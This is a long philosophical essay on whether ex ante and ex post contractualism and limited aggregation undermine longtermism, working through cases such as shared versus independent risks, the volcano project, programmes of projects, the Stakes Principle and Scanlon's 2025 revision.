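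Francis thinks the problem extends to shared risks. If we should save the 800 New Yorkers instead of Ted, and only individuals have claims, then a claim against a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death must be relevant to a claim against certain death. Each New Yorker runs the same risk when the danger is shared and all eight million will die together or not at all. Francis holds that the relevance of a New Yorker's claim cannot depend on how many others have equally strong claims, or on whether we can satisfy their claims along with hers. So her claim is also relevant in the shared case, and we should save the New Yorkers rather than the hundred Texans, since this saves 800 lives in expectation. The same reasoning would seem to favour Arthur's research.

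### Frick's pluralism

Frick accepts that the ex ante view goes too far. If a thousand other miners work in the mine instead of a hundred, we can expect to save twenty of them by making it safer. Frick doesn't commit to a number, but he thinks that at around that point we should let Jones die. He therefore treats people's ex ante claims as only one part of what we owe to each other. He thinks we also have reasons to promote people's well-being, whoever they turn out to be, and that these can outweigh Jones's claim when saving him would lead to many more deaths.

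Rose's "prevention paradox" is that we want to save the greatest number but also to help those most at risk, and in preventive medicine we often have to choose between them. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many of these cases but may not fit all of them, and so may not be a complete ethics of risk.

Rüger and Francis are unconvinced by pluralism. Rüger complains that it is ad hoc, and that an ex post contractualist could equally appeal to overall well-being whenever her theory gave the wrong answer. Francis, following Seth Lazar, points out that if we add up everyone's well-being, enough headaches will outweigh a death. Frick recognises this, and wants his reasons of well-being to add up when lives are at stake on both sides, but not when headaches compete with a life. But a principle that did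 this would already be a theory of limited aggregation under risk, and it is not clear what the ex ante claims would add to it.

Even if pluralism works, it may not preserve much of the case against longtermism. Heikkinen recognises this in a footnote. To keep the verdict on Sarah's Choice plausible, he stipulates that the research has a higher expected value than the cash transfers, but not overwhelmingly higher. Longtermists, however, usually claim the difference is overwhelming. The table compares Frick's cases with Arthur's choice and with spending $4,000 on AI safety instead of using it to save one life. It uses Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate and assumes that the miners' accidents are independent.

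| Choice | Expected lives saved for each life given up | Chance of saving anyone in the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Jones or 100 other miners | 2 | 87% |
| Arthur's patients or AI research | 5 | 1 in 2 million |
| Jones or 1,000 other miners | 20 | Virtually certain |
| One life now or $4,000 for AI safety | 4,000 | 1 in 25 billion |

If our reasons of well-being depend on the expected number of lives, a pluralist who gives up Jones for twenty miners will find it hard to refuse to give up one person for 4,000. Arthur might still treat his patients, because a ratio of five to one is closer to the case where Frick saves Jones. But then the objection to longtermism would apply only to projects that do slightly more good than the alternatives, and longtermists could easily concede those.

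A pluralist could instead say that these reasons become decisive only when many people are likely to die. In the larger mine, it is virtually certain that other miners will die as a result if we save Jones, whereas if a donor spends $4,000 on saving someone today, almost certainly no one else will die as a result. On this version, the objection to longtermism still holds even when the expected loss of life is enormous. We can't use Frick's example of the larger mine to decide which version to accept, because the expected loss of life there is also virtually certain to happen.

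## When everyone is saved or no one is

In the case of the two missiles, the ex ante view allows a thousand people to die because nobody knows which thousand they will be. The ex post view doesn't allow this, because each of the thousand, whoever they turn out to be, has a claim against certain death as strong as Bob's. This makes the ex post view attractive to anyone who wants to combine anti-aggregative ethics with longtermism. We have no idea who will be living in the year 3000, but if something we did now were sure to save some of them, their claims would be as strong as anyone's.

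In cases like Frick's vaccines, the view requires us to make everyone's prospects worse, but a longtermist might accept this drawback.

Curran argues that the ex post view will disappoint longtermists anyway, because the disasters they worry about most would kill everyone together.

### Fifty deaths, or a hundred million

Arthur can either treat ten dying patients or halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. Curran compares this with a variant in which each of the 100 million faces the same risk independently of the others.

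In the variant, we can expect about 100 deaths without Arthur's donation and about 50 with it. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the chance that the donation saves nobody is only

(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)^100,000,000 ≈ e⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²

We can find the ex post claims by making a numbered list of the people who will die. Someone will almost certainly be first whatever Arthur does, so the donation makes almost no difference to that position. But the chance that at least 75 people die is about 99.6% without the donation and less than 0.1% with it, so whoever would be 75th has a claim almost as strong as one against certain death. The people in nearly thirty positions have claims at more than 90% of full strength, and all the claims add up to fifty. Curran simplifies this to fifty claims against death. Arthur's patients have only ten, so he should fund the research.

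In the original case, the donation saves either all 100 million people or no one, so it can't save exactly fifty. The chance that it saves no one is 99.99995%. Because the list of the dead is either empty or includes everyone, the first position on it and the hundred-millionth have exactly the same claim. Arthur therefore has to consider 100 million claims, each worth five ten-millionths of a claim against certain death.

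These claims also add up to fifty. In her 2022 paper, Curran points out that the two versions of the case would come out the same if we could aggregate, because we could add up the 100 million deaths first and then weight the total by its probability. But a non-aggregationist has to weight each claim separately. She then compares one patient with one citizen, finds that the patient's claim is two million times as strong, and tells Arthur to pay for the treatment. This is the same ratio as on the ex ante view, because when everyone shares the same fate, it makes no difference whether we pick people out by name or by their position on the list.

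### Why Curran won't add them up

A limited aggregationist could still add up the citizens' claims if they were relevant to the patients' claims. Curran denies that they are, and asks what Arthur could say to the ten patients if he let them die. If the risks are independent, Arthur can tell them that about fifty other people would have died if he had treated them. He can't say this if the risk is shared, because he is then almost certain that no one else would have died.

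The research saves fifty lives *in expectation*, but Arthur does not *expect* it to save anyone, just as nobody who rolls a die expects to roll 3.5. Curran thinks expected numbers of deaths matter morally only as a guide to what will probably happen, because that is what we can appeal to when we justify our choices to people. They are an excellent guide when risks are independent, but when everyone shares the same risk, the expected number of deaths can't be the actual number.

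She also says that we don't expect any real person to suffer the harm that the combined claim represents. This adds little, because no one suffers fifty deaths when the risks are independent either. The difference is that then each of the fifty deaths will probably happen to someone, so this seems to repeat the previous point.

The Sacrifice Test gives Curran a separate argument. She says I would be wrong to let someone die because saving him would raise my chance of dying in a catastrophe by five ten-millionths. The test also helps explain why the two versions differ. If the risks are independent and we could somehow tell a citizen that she was 75th on the list, she would learn that she will almost certainly die unless Arthur funds the research. She would not have to accept near-certain death to save a stranger. If the risk is shared, she would learn nothing new from her position, and her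 claim would remain as weak as before.

### Does it matter whether people die together?

Curran's verdict conflicts with a principle that many people find obvious, which *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. Under this principle, we should treat two cases alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the possible losses are distributed over the possible outcomes. Curran rejected the principle by name in 2022, and she makes the same argument in her 2025 paper without naming the principle.

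Steuwer tests the principle with three variants of the case in which one option costs Bob Johnson of Florida a leg and the other endangers forty million Californians. In each variant, every Californian has a one-in-forty-million chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is one. In Wheel, a roulette wheel in the sky drops a ball that kills exactly one Californian. In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian and may fire, so there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies and a 26% chance that at least two do. In Gas, a cloud of gas either becomes toxic and kills all of them or kills no one.

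If Bob should lose his leg to prevent Wheel, it seems he should also lose it to prevent Guns. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros disagrees because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid a situation in which someone will definitely be harmed. He would prefer a 50% chance of one death and a 25% chance of two to the certainty of one death. Steuwer replies that someone's death is just as bad for her if another person dies too. If we care more about whether anyone dies than about whether a second person does, we give the second person's death less weight, and it is hard to see how we could justify that to her.

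But then the same should be true of Gas, which is a problem for the ex post view. Once we weight claims by probability, the strongest claim against releasing the gas is against a one-in-forty-million risk of death, which is trivial compared with losing a leg. An ex post theorist who objects to Wheel can object to Gas only by adding up forty million trivial claims. She refuses to add up such claims when millions of football fans want to keep watching a match while a technician suffers electric shocks. Steuwer concludes that the ex post theorist has to give up equal treatment. As a result, the ex post view sometimes neglects unidentified victims too, which is its supporters' objection to the ex ante view.

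Curran accepts this consequence. Her position is harder to accept if we connect the citizens' fates gradually. Suppose the 100 million people live in communities of equal size. Everyone in a community lives or dies together, independently of the other communities.

| Size of each community | Expected lives saved | Chance that Arthur's donation saves anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Virtually certain |
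| 10 | 50 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 50 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 50 | 0.005% |
| 100 million | 50 | 0.00005% |

Arthur can reasonably expect to save someone if families of ten share a fate, but not if towns of ten thousand do. So at some group size in between, he should switch from funding the research to treating the patients. Many moral distinctions have blurred edges, so this alone isn't much of an objection. It is stranger that his obligation changes even though each citizen faces the same risk in every row and the donation reduces it by the same amount. The only reason he could give a citizen for no longer having to help her is that more of her neighbours would die with her.

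Francis would reject this answer, since he thinks the relevance of someone's claim doesn't depend on whether other people share her fate. Curran can reply that on the ex post view Arthur was responding to the claims of the people who would die, not to that citizen's claim as such, and in the last row there will almost certainly be no such people. Whether that reply is satisfying depends on what attracted us to the ex post view. The reply fits the thought that real deaths should count even when we can't identify who will die, but not the thought that people should count equally however a risk is distributed.

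### A gun and a box

The most recent argument against equal treatment has a different basis. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, asks us to choose between two acts. You can point a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at someone and pull the trigger once, or you can press a button that destroys an opaque box, which has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is one-sixth either way.

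Zameska thinks you should destroy the box. Contractualism is about justifying ourselves to people who exist or will exist, and we know that there is someone in front of the gun. If you fire to spare whoever is in the box, and the box is empty, you have put a real person in danger for the sake of nobody. Destroying the box avoids this risk. When the harms are equal, Zameska therefore gives priority to *definite standpoints*, which we know someone occupies, over *indefinite* ones, which may be empty.

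This supports Curran less than it might seem to. Arthur's 100 million citizens are alive now, so their standpoints are as definite as the patients'. Zameska also uses a version of the ex post view that does not weight claims by the probability of harm, so each citizen could presumably object to the treatment with the full strength of a claim against death, and Arthur would have to fund the research. The distinction counts against longtermism only when we are unsure whether there will be anyone to help, as we are with people ten thousand years from now, who will exist only if humanity survives that long.

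Zameska concedes that the argument still seems to tell us to destroy the box even if there is a one-in-six chance that it contains a hundred people, and that this is extremely implausible. Zameska blames contractualism's general ban on aggregation, and grants that someone could treat the result as a reason to reject contractualism.

### Relevance first, or probability first?

Limited aggregationists can also resist Curran by reversing the order of her steps. She weights each claim by its probability and then asks whether it is relevant. If we instead compare the harms first, the citizens' claims are relevant, since both the patients and the citizens would die. We then add up the claims and weight them by probability, which gives fifty against ten, so Arthur should fund the research.

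Curran replies that this brings back the problem of the flight path over the island. If we judge relevance before considering probability, the passengers' claims to a convenient journey are irrelevant next to the islander's claim against death, and we have to forbid the route, however small the risk.

This is a good objection to a theory that *only* compares unweighted harms. But a limited aggregationist could say that a claim is relevant if it passes either test. The passengers' claims are relevant because they are strong enough compared with the islander's after weighting, and the citizens' are relevant because the harm they might suffer is as serious as the patients'. She can then allow the flights and fund the research.

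The combined test has its own problem, which is that it can rank options in a circle. Arthur's donation to the research gives each citizen about thirteen minutes of expected life. Suppose he could instead spare each of them a bad headache that lasts all evening. That is surely worth more to them than thirteen minutes, so he should prevent the headaches rather than fund the research. He should also fund the research rather than treat the ten patients, but treat the patients rather than prevent any number of headaches. Limited aggregation already produces such circles in cases without risk (broken wrists, paralysis and death form one), so its defenders may accept this one too.

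Steuwer considers a related proposal, which treats a small risk of death as a different kind of claim from a small but certain harm. He objects that it still doesn't treat identified and unidentified victims alike. Enough disappointed football fans could outweigh a million people whose tiny risks of death add up to one expected death, but no number of fans could outweigh one identified person who is about to die. The combined test has the same consequence. He also thinks the proposal gives tiny risks too much weight in simpler cases. If we can save only one of two people, and saving the first would expose someone else to the trivial risk of an ambulance journey, that risk shouldn't decide which of the two lives.

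Extending limited aggregation to risk has proved difficult even outside debates about the far future. Seth Lazar addressed the problem in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* (2018), and Joe Horton criticized anti-aggregative views in *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017) and *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020). Steuwer's *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* reconstructs a precise version of limited aggregation based on ex post claims and argues that it leads to a dilemma. So there may be ways to combine relevance with probability other than Curran's, but all of them may have serious problems.

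### The volcano

Curran herself raises what may be the most damaging objection to her view. In a case she calls Natural Disaster, a city of ten million people lies below a volcano, and there is a 0.05% chance that an eruption will kill them all. An expensive engineering project would eliminate the danger. Elsewhere, a man called Donald will die unless he gets an expensive treatment. We can afford only one.

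The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But the residents will all die or all survive, so ex post there are ten million claims, each worth one two-thousandth of a claim against certain death. Compared with any one of them, Donald's claim is far stronger. The ex ante view gives the same result. Curran says that governments seem to be morally required to protect people from such disasters, even when this leaves less money for patients like Donald, and that any minimally plausible theory ought at least to allow it. At the end of her 2025 paper, she suggests that perhaps no moral theory can both support saving the man in Late Train and consistently let us deal with natural disasters and catastrophic risks.

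Limited aggregationists may be better placed here than Curran suggests. The project reduces each resident's risk of death by a thousand times as much as Arthur's donation reduces each citizen's. Harry has to cross the road to save a choking child if the danger is tiny, but it is less obvious that he has to if one in every two thousand people who cross is killed. If he may refuse, a claim against such a risk passes the Sacrifice Test. It might then be relevant to Donald's claim, and the residents' claims would outweigh his by 5,000 to one. Contractualists who make only pairwise comparisons cannot give this reply, but Curran offers them two others.

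### Programmes of projects

She first suggests that we assess whole programmes instead of single projects. Suppose you can either save one life or get one ticket in a lottery with very many tickets. If your ticket wins, 100,000 people who would otherwise have died will live. You don't expect to win, so on the ex post view you should save the one. Now suppose you can either save many lives or get one ticket in each of many such lotteries. With enough lotteries, you can be confident that one of your tickets will win, and the claims of the people you would save become nearly as strong as claims against certain death. These people also far outnumber those you would have saved directly.

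A country that protects itself against hundreds of floods, earthquakes and eruptions is in the second situation. It can expect the programme as a whole to save a life, even if it doesn't expect any particular project to.

Curran argues that this would also justify a programme of projects against global catastrophes only if the programme were impossibly large. If each project has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* projects succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the number of projects needed, using the figures for the volcano and for Arthur's donation.

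| Chance of at least one success | Projects needed at 0.05% each | Projects needed at five in ten million each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,390 | about 1.4 million |
| 70% | about 2,410 | about 2.4 million |
| 99% | about 9,210 | about 9.2 million |

The middle column also gives the defence little support. No country has 1,390 volcanoes that each threaten ten million people, let alone 9,210. The defence works for floods and earthquakes because they happen often, but it helps much less with the case Curran introduced it to solve.

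The projects in the last column are also unlikely to be independent. Curran mentions that projects against catastrophic risks tend to share assumptions and models, so if one is useless, many others may be too. More basically, many of them target the same catastrophe, so their combined chance of preventing it can't exceed the chance that it would otherwise happen. Arthur's country faces a one-in-a-million risk, and a second donation as effective as the first would remove it. No further donation could then help, and the chance that the two donations had saved anyone would still be only one in a million.

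A programme to prevent a single catastrophe can't be more likely to save people than the catastrophe was to happen without it. So the size of the original risk matters more for programmes than for single donations. If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction and a worldwide effort could remove most of it, the people the effort might save would have claims almost a tenth as strong as claims against certain death. Pairwise comparison would still favour a dying patient, but a limited aggregationist might well count those claims. On Greaves and MacAskill's more cautious assumption of a 0.1% risk of AI catastrophe over the coming century, if a programme could remove the entire risk, each person would have a claim twice as strong as that of someone living under the volcano.

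### What a programme can justify

One problem with the defence, Curran admits, is that many worthwhile programmes are likely, but not almost certain, to save lives. If a programme has a 70% chance of saving people from a natural disaster, each of them has a claim only 70% as strong as Donald's. Under pairwise comparison, we should save Donald, even if the programme would protect 100,000 people. Curran suggests that a contractualist could accept this limitation, since the defence at least justifies the programmes that it would be most absurd to reject. Alternatively, the contractualist could adopt limited aggregation. A 70% claim is surely relevant to Donald's, so two such claims would together outweigh his.

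The other problem is piggybacking. Suppose a set of projects will almost certainly save lives, and we add one that does nothing. The larger set will also almost certainly save lives. According to Curran, it remains justified as long as the new project doesn't undermine the others and doesn't sacrifice other people's claims that are as strong and as numerous as those in favour of the whole set. This condition is very weak. If the set saves thousands of people, we could apparently add a useless project even if the money spent on it would have saved Donald.

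Arthur's AI research could join a national disaster programme in the same way, so the defence seems to allow the projects that Curran wants to exclude. Requiring each project to make enough difference by itself would also exclude the volcano project, since we needed to consider programmes precisely because that project makes only a 0.05% difference by itself.

Both problems arise because the ex post view can condemn each of many choices taken separately but approve of all of them taken together. Philosophers usually regard this as a defect, and Curran cites a 2016 paper in which Caspar Hare argues the point. Curran uses this feature to save the disaster programme, but that leaves us without a way to decide what belongs to a programme. A minister who approves ten thousand projects in one budget does the right thing, but if she approves them one at a time, turning away a patient each time,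 she seems to act wrongly ten thousand times. It is also unclear whether a private donor like Arthur should consider only his own gift or everything humanity is doing about AI.

### Why the chance is low

Curran's second suggestion is to set programmes aside and ask why a single project is unlikely to save anyone. The engineering project would certainly work if the volcano erupted, and will probably save nobody only because an eruption is unlikely. Similarly, we know that earthquake-resistant buildings and good evacuation plans save lives in a disaster. Projects to shape the far future are unlikely to save anyone for a different reason. A catastrophe may be quite likely, but we don't know how to prevent it.

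She thinks this matters because the longer we wait, the more likely it becomes that the volcano will erupt and the project will save people. Waiting does not make us any better at controlling the distant future. So we can expect the volcano project, unlike a typical longtermist project, to save lives eventually.

If the 0.05% chance of an eruption is per year, an eruption becomes more likely than not after about 1,390 years. If it is per decade, that takes nearly 14,000 years. The engineering would have to last that long, and nearly all of the people it saved would be future people. Curran calls it peculiar that the ex post view can still favour long-term projects that reliably protect people from harms that are very likely to happen eventually.

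This also divides longtermist projects in an unexpected way. Curran includes asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes among the catastrophic risks, but a reliable system for deflecting asteroids would be more like the volcano project than like Arthur's research. We would know that it works, and if we maintained it for long enough, it would almost certainly save someone. AI research might be similar if it could produce a safeguard that was sure to work whenever a dangerous system appeared. But Donald will be dead long before any of this happens. He could fairly ask why we may count everyone the volcano project will save over the next 14,000 years when each person living under the volcano today has no stronger a claim than before.

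## Whether enormous stakes override individual claims

A longtermist could tell Donald more bluntly that too much is at stake for us to save him. Most of us accept this sort of answer in some cases. We ought not to lie, but we should lie to a murderer if ten people will otherwise die. Greaves and MacAskill rely on this idea to argue from axiological to deontic longtermism.

### From the best option to the obligatory one

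They start from the claim that when the best option for the far future is best overall, it is usually best by a huge margin. If civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, as Greaves and MacAskill supposed in 2019, its expected future is 100,000 times as long as the coming century. So a project that does only a hundredth as much good per century as the best short-term project would still do about a thousand times as much good overall.

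They then argue that constraints and prerogatives lose their force as the stakes rise. A constraint forbids certain ways of producing the best outcome, such as lying or killing, while a prerogative lets us give extra weight to our own lives and projects. According to what Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle, both become insignificant by comparison when enough value is at stake, and we ought to do what is best.

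The size of the margin depends on the project. On Greaves and MacAskill's middle population estimate, $100 spent on detecting asteroids does 12 times as much good as $100 spent on bednets, and $100 spent on AI safety does 40 million times as much. Even a moderate deontologist, who thinks that constraints give way when enough is at stake, would not let a surgeon kill one patient to save twelve.

By 2021 Greaves and MacAskill had narrowed the principle so that it requires choosing a near-best option only if the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint applies and the agent's prerogatives are comparatively minor. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, notes that they also restrict deontic longtermism to the most important decisions agents face today. An online essay, *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, argues that the narrower principle is extremely modest, because moderate deontologists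 already let high enough stakes override even the most serious side-constraints.

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill claimed that on any plausible non-consequentialist theory, their case for axiological longtermism also establishes deontic longtermism. They dismissed anti-aggregative views with the examples of voting and of fighting in the Second World War, but Heikkinen replies that these examples count at most against strictly non-aggregative views.

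### Lies, killings and broken nails

Heikkinen also objects to the examples that make the Stakes Principle attractive. If you lie to the murderer, ten people escape death, and the murderer has only a claim not to be lied to. If you kill one person to save thousands, everyone involved has a claim against death. In both cases, the people who gain when you break the constraint have claims at least as strong as those of the person who loses.

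The size of the total is irrelevant in the murderer case, since you should lie even if only one person would otherwise die. It does matter when killing one person would save thousands, because a moderate deontologist would kill one to save thousands but not to save two. But each of those thousands has a claim as strong as the victim's, and limited aggregationists accept adding such claims together.

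Heikkinen then imagines that we could ensure that nobody in the history of the universe has a broken nail, but only by leaving one person to die. He stipulates that the broken nails we would prevent would together amount to an overwhelmingly large harm. The Stakes Principle implies that we should let the person die. Someone who would stop the train in Late Train however many passengers it carried will find this as hard to accept as running over the man.

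The narrower principle has the same implication. We can suppose the stakes are as high as we like, and we would not break any ordinary side-constraint, because we would be letting someone die rather than killing him. Prerogatives don't matter either, since neither option requires a sacrifice from the agent. We could avoid the implication by treating the duty to satisfy the strongest claim as a side-constraint. But then a serious side-constraint would apply whenever a donor could save a dying patient instead, and the principle would not require her to fund a longtermist project.

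Appealing to moderate deontology settles little, because a moderate deontologist can hold that the stakes override a constraint only when they include enough *relevant* claims.

### Deaths that will probably not happen

A catastrophe that kills everyone is much worse for each victim than a broken nail. But Arthur's donation adds only thirteen minutes to each citizen's life expectancy, so it is unclear which of Heikkinen's examples the donation resembles.

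Suppose a machine is about to pick 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive at random and kill them, so each person's risk is one in a million. You can stop it only by killing an innocent engineer. If you may kill one person to save thousands, you may presumably kill the engineer. So the stakes can be high enough to override a moral constraint even when each person's risk is tiny.

Suppose instead that the machine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, and will otherwise do nothing. The expected number of deaths is still 8,000. But many people who would kill the engineer to stop the first machine would hesitate here, because killing him would almost certainly save no one.

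| Option with the larger total | Strongest claim in its favour | Competing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to save ten people | Against certain death | Against being lied to |
| Killing one person to save thousands | Against certain death | Against certain death |
| Stopping the machine that will kill 8,000 | Ex post, against certain death; ex ante, against a one-in-a-million risk | Against certain death |
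| Stopping the machine that might kill everyone | Against a one-in-a-million risk of death | Against certain death |
| Preventing every broken nail | Against a broken nail | Against certain death |

On Curran's view, the machine that might kill everyone is like the broken-nail cases, because each claim against it is trivial once weighted by probability. But if the severity of a harm can make a claim relevant however unlikely the harm is, the machine is like the killing cases.

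Both classifications leave something out. If the machine does kill everyone, eight billion people will each lose as much as the engineer would have, whereas no one could lose more than a nail in Heikkinen's example. But you have to justify killing the engineer before you know what the machine will do, and he can point out that you don't expect to save anyone. So we can't learn much about stakes of this sort from either kind of example.

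To support the Stakes Principle here, we would need a case in which a tiny chance of saving billions clearly outweighs a claim to be saved from certain death. The volcano case comes closest, because governments seem permitted to fund the engineering project and let Donald die. But each resident's risk there is 500 times as large as in the machine case.

Human extinction is even harder to classify, because the stakes are astronomical only if we count possible people's claims to exist. None of the cases that make the Stakes Principle plausible involve such claims.

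### Retreating to claims about value

Longtermists could concede all this and defend only axiological longtermism, which deontic anti-aggregative views don't challenge. Heikkinen explains that this might satisfy them because effective altruists want to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, and they can use the answer whether or not anyone has a duty to act on it.

Heikkinen replies that longtermists would give up more in this retreat than they realise. Axiological longtermism alone is much less controversial, since it follows fairly naturally from utilitarianism. More importantly, anti-aggregative views can forbid the longtermist option, because they require us to satisfy the strongest claim even when another option would be better overall. Knowing which option is best doesn't guide us if we may not choose it. Mogensen's objection to deontic longtermism is milder in this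 respect, since it leaves us free to improve the far future if we want to.

This may apply even to a donor who wants only to do the most good. In a footnote about Shivani, the philanthropist with $10,000, Greaves and MacAskill say that her aim makes the step from axiological to deontic longtermism almost trivial. This is right if "ought" refers to what would best achieve her aim. But having an aim does not make it permissible to pursue it. A surgeon who wants only to save as many lives as possible is still not permitted to kill a patient for his organs. Likewise, if an anti-aggregative view is correct, Shivani may have to pay for a dying patient's treatment even if she rightly believes that another gift would do far more good.

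She could still use axiological longtermism to choose between two research projects, or to rank whatever options the anti-aggregative view permits.

*In defense of stakes sensitivity* also replies that good people want to act well, not merely to do their duty. A reason to do more good can therefore be decisive even if it doesn't create a duty. This would help Shivani if funding the research were optional, but not if it were wrong.

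Private donors may have a better defence. Most of us think Shivani may spend her $10,000 on a sailing boat, even though the money could save someone's life. It would be strange if she could buy the boat but not fund research she cares about just as much and that might help other people. On this defence, she may fund the research because people are allowed to pursue their own projects, not because the stakes are enormous. She could support an opera house for the same reason.

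An anti-aggregationist might answer that once Shivani decides to give the money away to help others, she has to consider whose claim is strongest. (In the collapsing building, someone willing to lose his arms is not permitted to save only one child when he could save both.) A health minister can't use this defence, because public money is not hers to spend on her own projects.

### Theories of value that do not add

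Some critics of axiological longtermism deny that the value of a world is a sum. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a theory of value *additive* if each individual contributes to the total independently of everyone else. Total utilitarianism is additive, but average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average well-being, is not.

In their example, ten billion people exist, each with well-being of 1, and we can either raise everyone to 2 or create some number of new people at 1.5. On total utilitarianism, creating people is better if we create more than about 6.7 billion of them. On average utilitarianism, it is always worse, because an average of 2 is higher than any average of 1s and 1.5s.

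But this calculation ignores everyone whom our choice does not affect. Suppose that this background population contains N individuals with average well-being z, and that the population we can affect contains n people with average well-being w. Then

overall average − z = n(w − z) / (N + n)

If N is far larger than n, the denominator is nearly the same whatever we do, so average utilitarianism ranks our options by n(w − z). *Critical-level utilitarianism*, which is additive, gives the same ranking if its critical level is z, meaning that an extra person makes the world better only when her well-being is above z.

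If the example includes a background population of ten trillion people with an average well-being of 0, average utilitarianism also favours creating new people once they number about 6.7 billion.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that several non-additive theories converge with additive ones in this way. Average utilitarianism and related theories converge with critical-level utilitarianism, and various egalitarian theories converge with prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. They also argue that the real background population is much larger than the present human one, because it includes past people and animals, and perhaps aliens. At any time in recent history, the Earth has contained trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals. They conclude that average utilitarians should care considerably more about avoiding existential catastrophe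 than they would if the background population were only the present human one.

The verdict depends on the background population's average well-being, since average utilitarians will oppose creating people with well-being of 1.5 if everyone else in the universe is at 1.6. The result also applies only when the additive theory ranks one option strictly above another. The non-additive theory then gives the same ranking if the background population is large enough, but if the additive theory ranks the options equally, the result implies nothing about how the non-additive theory ranks them.

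What counts as large enough also depends on the options, which matters a great deal when the future is astronomically large. With a background population of ten trillion at welfare level 0, raising the ten billion people from 1 to 2 increases the overall average by about 0.001. Creating people at 1.5 can increase it by at most 1.5, however many we create. So on average utilitarianism, even an infinitely long future at that level is only about 1,500 times as important as the improvement to present lives, and a one-in-a-billion chance of securing it is worth very little in comparison. This limit is higher with a larger background population, but still finite.

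Tarsney and Thomas's result therefore makes axiological longtermism less dependent on additive theories, but it does not answer anti-aggregative views. The theories it covers compare whole populations by how many individuals have each level of well-being, while deontic anti-aggregative views compare what particular people stand to gain or lose. Insects that died a million years ago have no claims on Arthur's donation, and their number doesn't affect how a patient's claim compares with a citizen's. Someone might instead make a claim about value, that no number of broken nails is as bad as a death. That theory cannot converge with critical-level utilitarianism or ordinary prioritarianism, because both imply that enough broken nails are worse than a death.

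### Whether longtermists should accommodate the objection

Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue that anti-aggregative views are false, rather than limit deontic longtermism to future claims comparable with the strongest present ones. He thinks this limit would exclude almost all longtermist projects suggested so far, because they resemble either Lisa's foundation or Sarah's donation to AI research. It would also exclude efforts to prevent extinction, which he considers too central to longtermism to give up for the sake of agreement with anti-aggregationists.

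He admits that further empirical research might reduce the conflict, because longtermism does not logically require its projects to combine a huge number of weak claims. But its defenders usually appeal to the number of future people, rather than to evidence that those people will face worse harms than we do.

This advice also has a drawback. Greaves and MacAskill wanted longtermism to appeal to people with very different moral views, but they would now have to persuade many of those people to change their minds about aggregation. They could argue that limited aggregation can rank options in a cycle, and that anti-aggregative views have trouble with the cases involving flight paths and volcanoes. These problems are serious, but a fully aggregative theory still implies that the bystander in Late Train should run over the man if enough passengers would otherwise be late. Someone may reasonably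 be more confident that this is wrong than they are in any theory of risk.

### Scanlon gives up pairwise comparison

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper for an October 2025 colloquium at New York University, Scanlon abandons the pairwise comparison that much of the contractualist objection to longtermism depends on. He now thinks this "strictly bilateral" interpretation, as he calls it, conflicts with contractualism, which asks us to justify principles in light of everyone's reasons.

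His new account begins with how reasons add up for one person. A father who could stay at work to revise a paper may have enough reason to go home because his wife wants help and his daughter wants him to listen to her music practice, even if neither reason would be enough alone.

Scanlon applies this to a rescuer who can save either one stranger on a rock or five on another. The lone stranger would like to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save the five. But he has to consider each of the five people's reasons for wanting to be saved, and these add up as reasons for *him* not to reject the principle. One of these reasons counterbalances his own, and the others make it unreasonable for him to insist on rejecting it.

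It is harder to show that the rescuer *must* save the larger group. Suppose that W, X, Y and Z are on one rock and A, B and C are on the other. W cannot object on behalf of all four, because Scanlon still holds that a person may reject a principle only for her personal reasons. But if she rejects the principle that lets the rescuer save the smaller group, X, Y and Z will also live. Their reasons counterbalance those of A, B and C, which leaves W's own reason unopposed, so she can reasonably reject the principle.

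This is still a kind of aggregation, although Scanlon places it within one person's deliberation. A supporter of Taurek might ask why the man alone on his rock should treat five strangers' deaths as a combined loss to consider, when none of the strangers would suffer more than he would. Scanlon answers that it seems irrational to consider only one of the opposing reasons. He suggests that, at least within contractualism, the bilateral interpretation made views like Taurek's look plausible.

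So far the argument covers only harms of equal strength. To extend it to a choice between deaths and paraplegia, we would have to decide how many cases of paraplegia balance one death, and Scanlon has no general method for this. He also doesn't want trivial reasons to add up. In Transmitter Room, his case of the technician who suffers electric shocks while football fans watch a match, he used to exclude the viewers' claims by banning all aggregation between people. He now says that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and that a stranger's momentary enjoyment is not relevant when someone is in such pain. Relevance depends partly on how the people involved are related, and he accepts that it is broadly a moral question.

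This brings contractualism much closer to limited aggregation. In Arthur's case, each patient's claim is two million times as strong as a citizen's. If we extend Scanlon's method and let two million citizens counterbalance one patient, 20 million will counterbalance all ten. Any of the remaining 80 million could then reject a principle that lets Arthur pay for the treatment. But if the citizens' claims are irrelevant, Arthur should treat the patients. Contractualists can no longer dismiss the citizens merely because each has a weaker claim. But Scanlon does not discuss tiny risks of death, so they can still argue, as Curran does, that the citizens' claims are too weak to be relevant.

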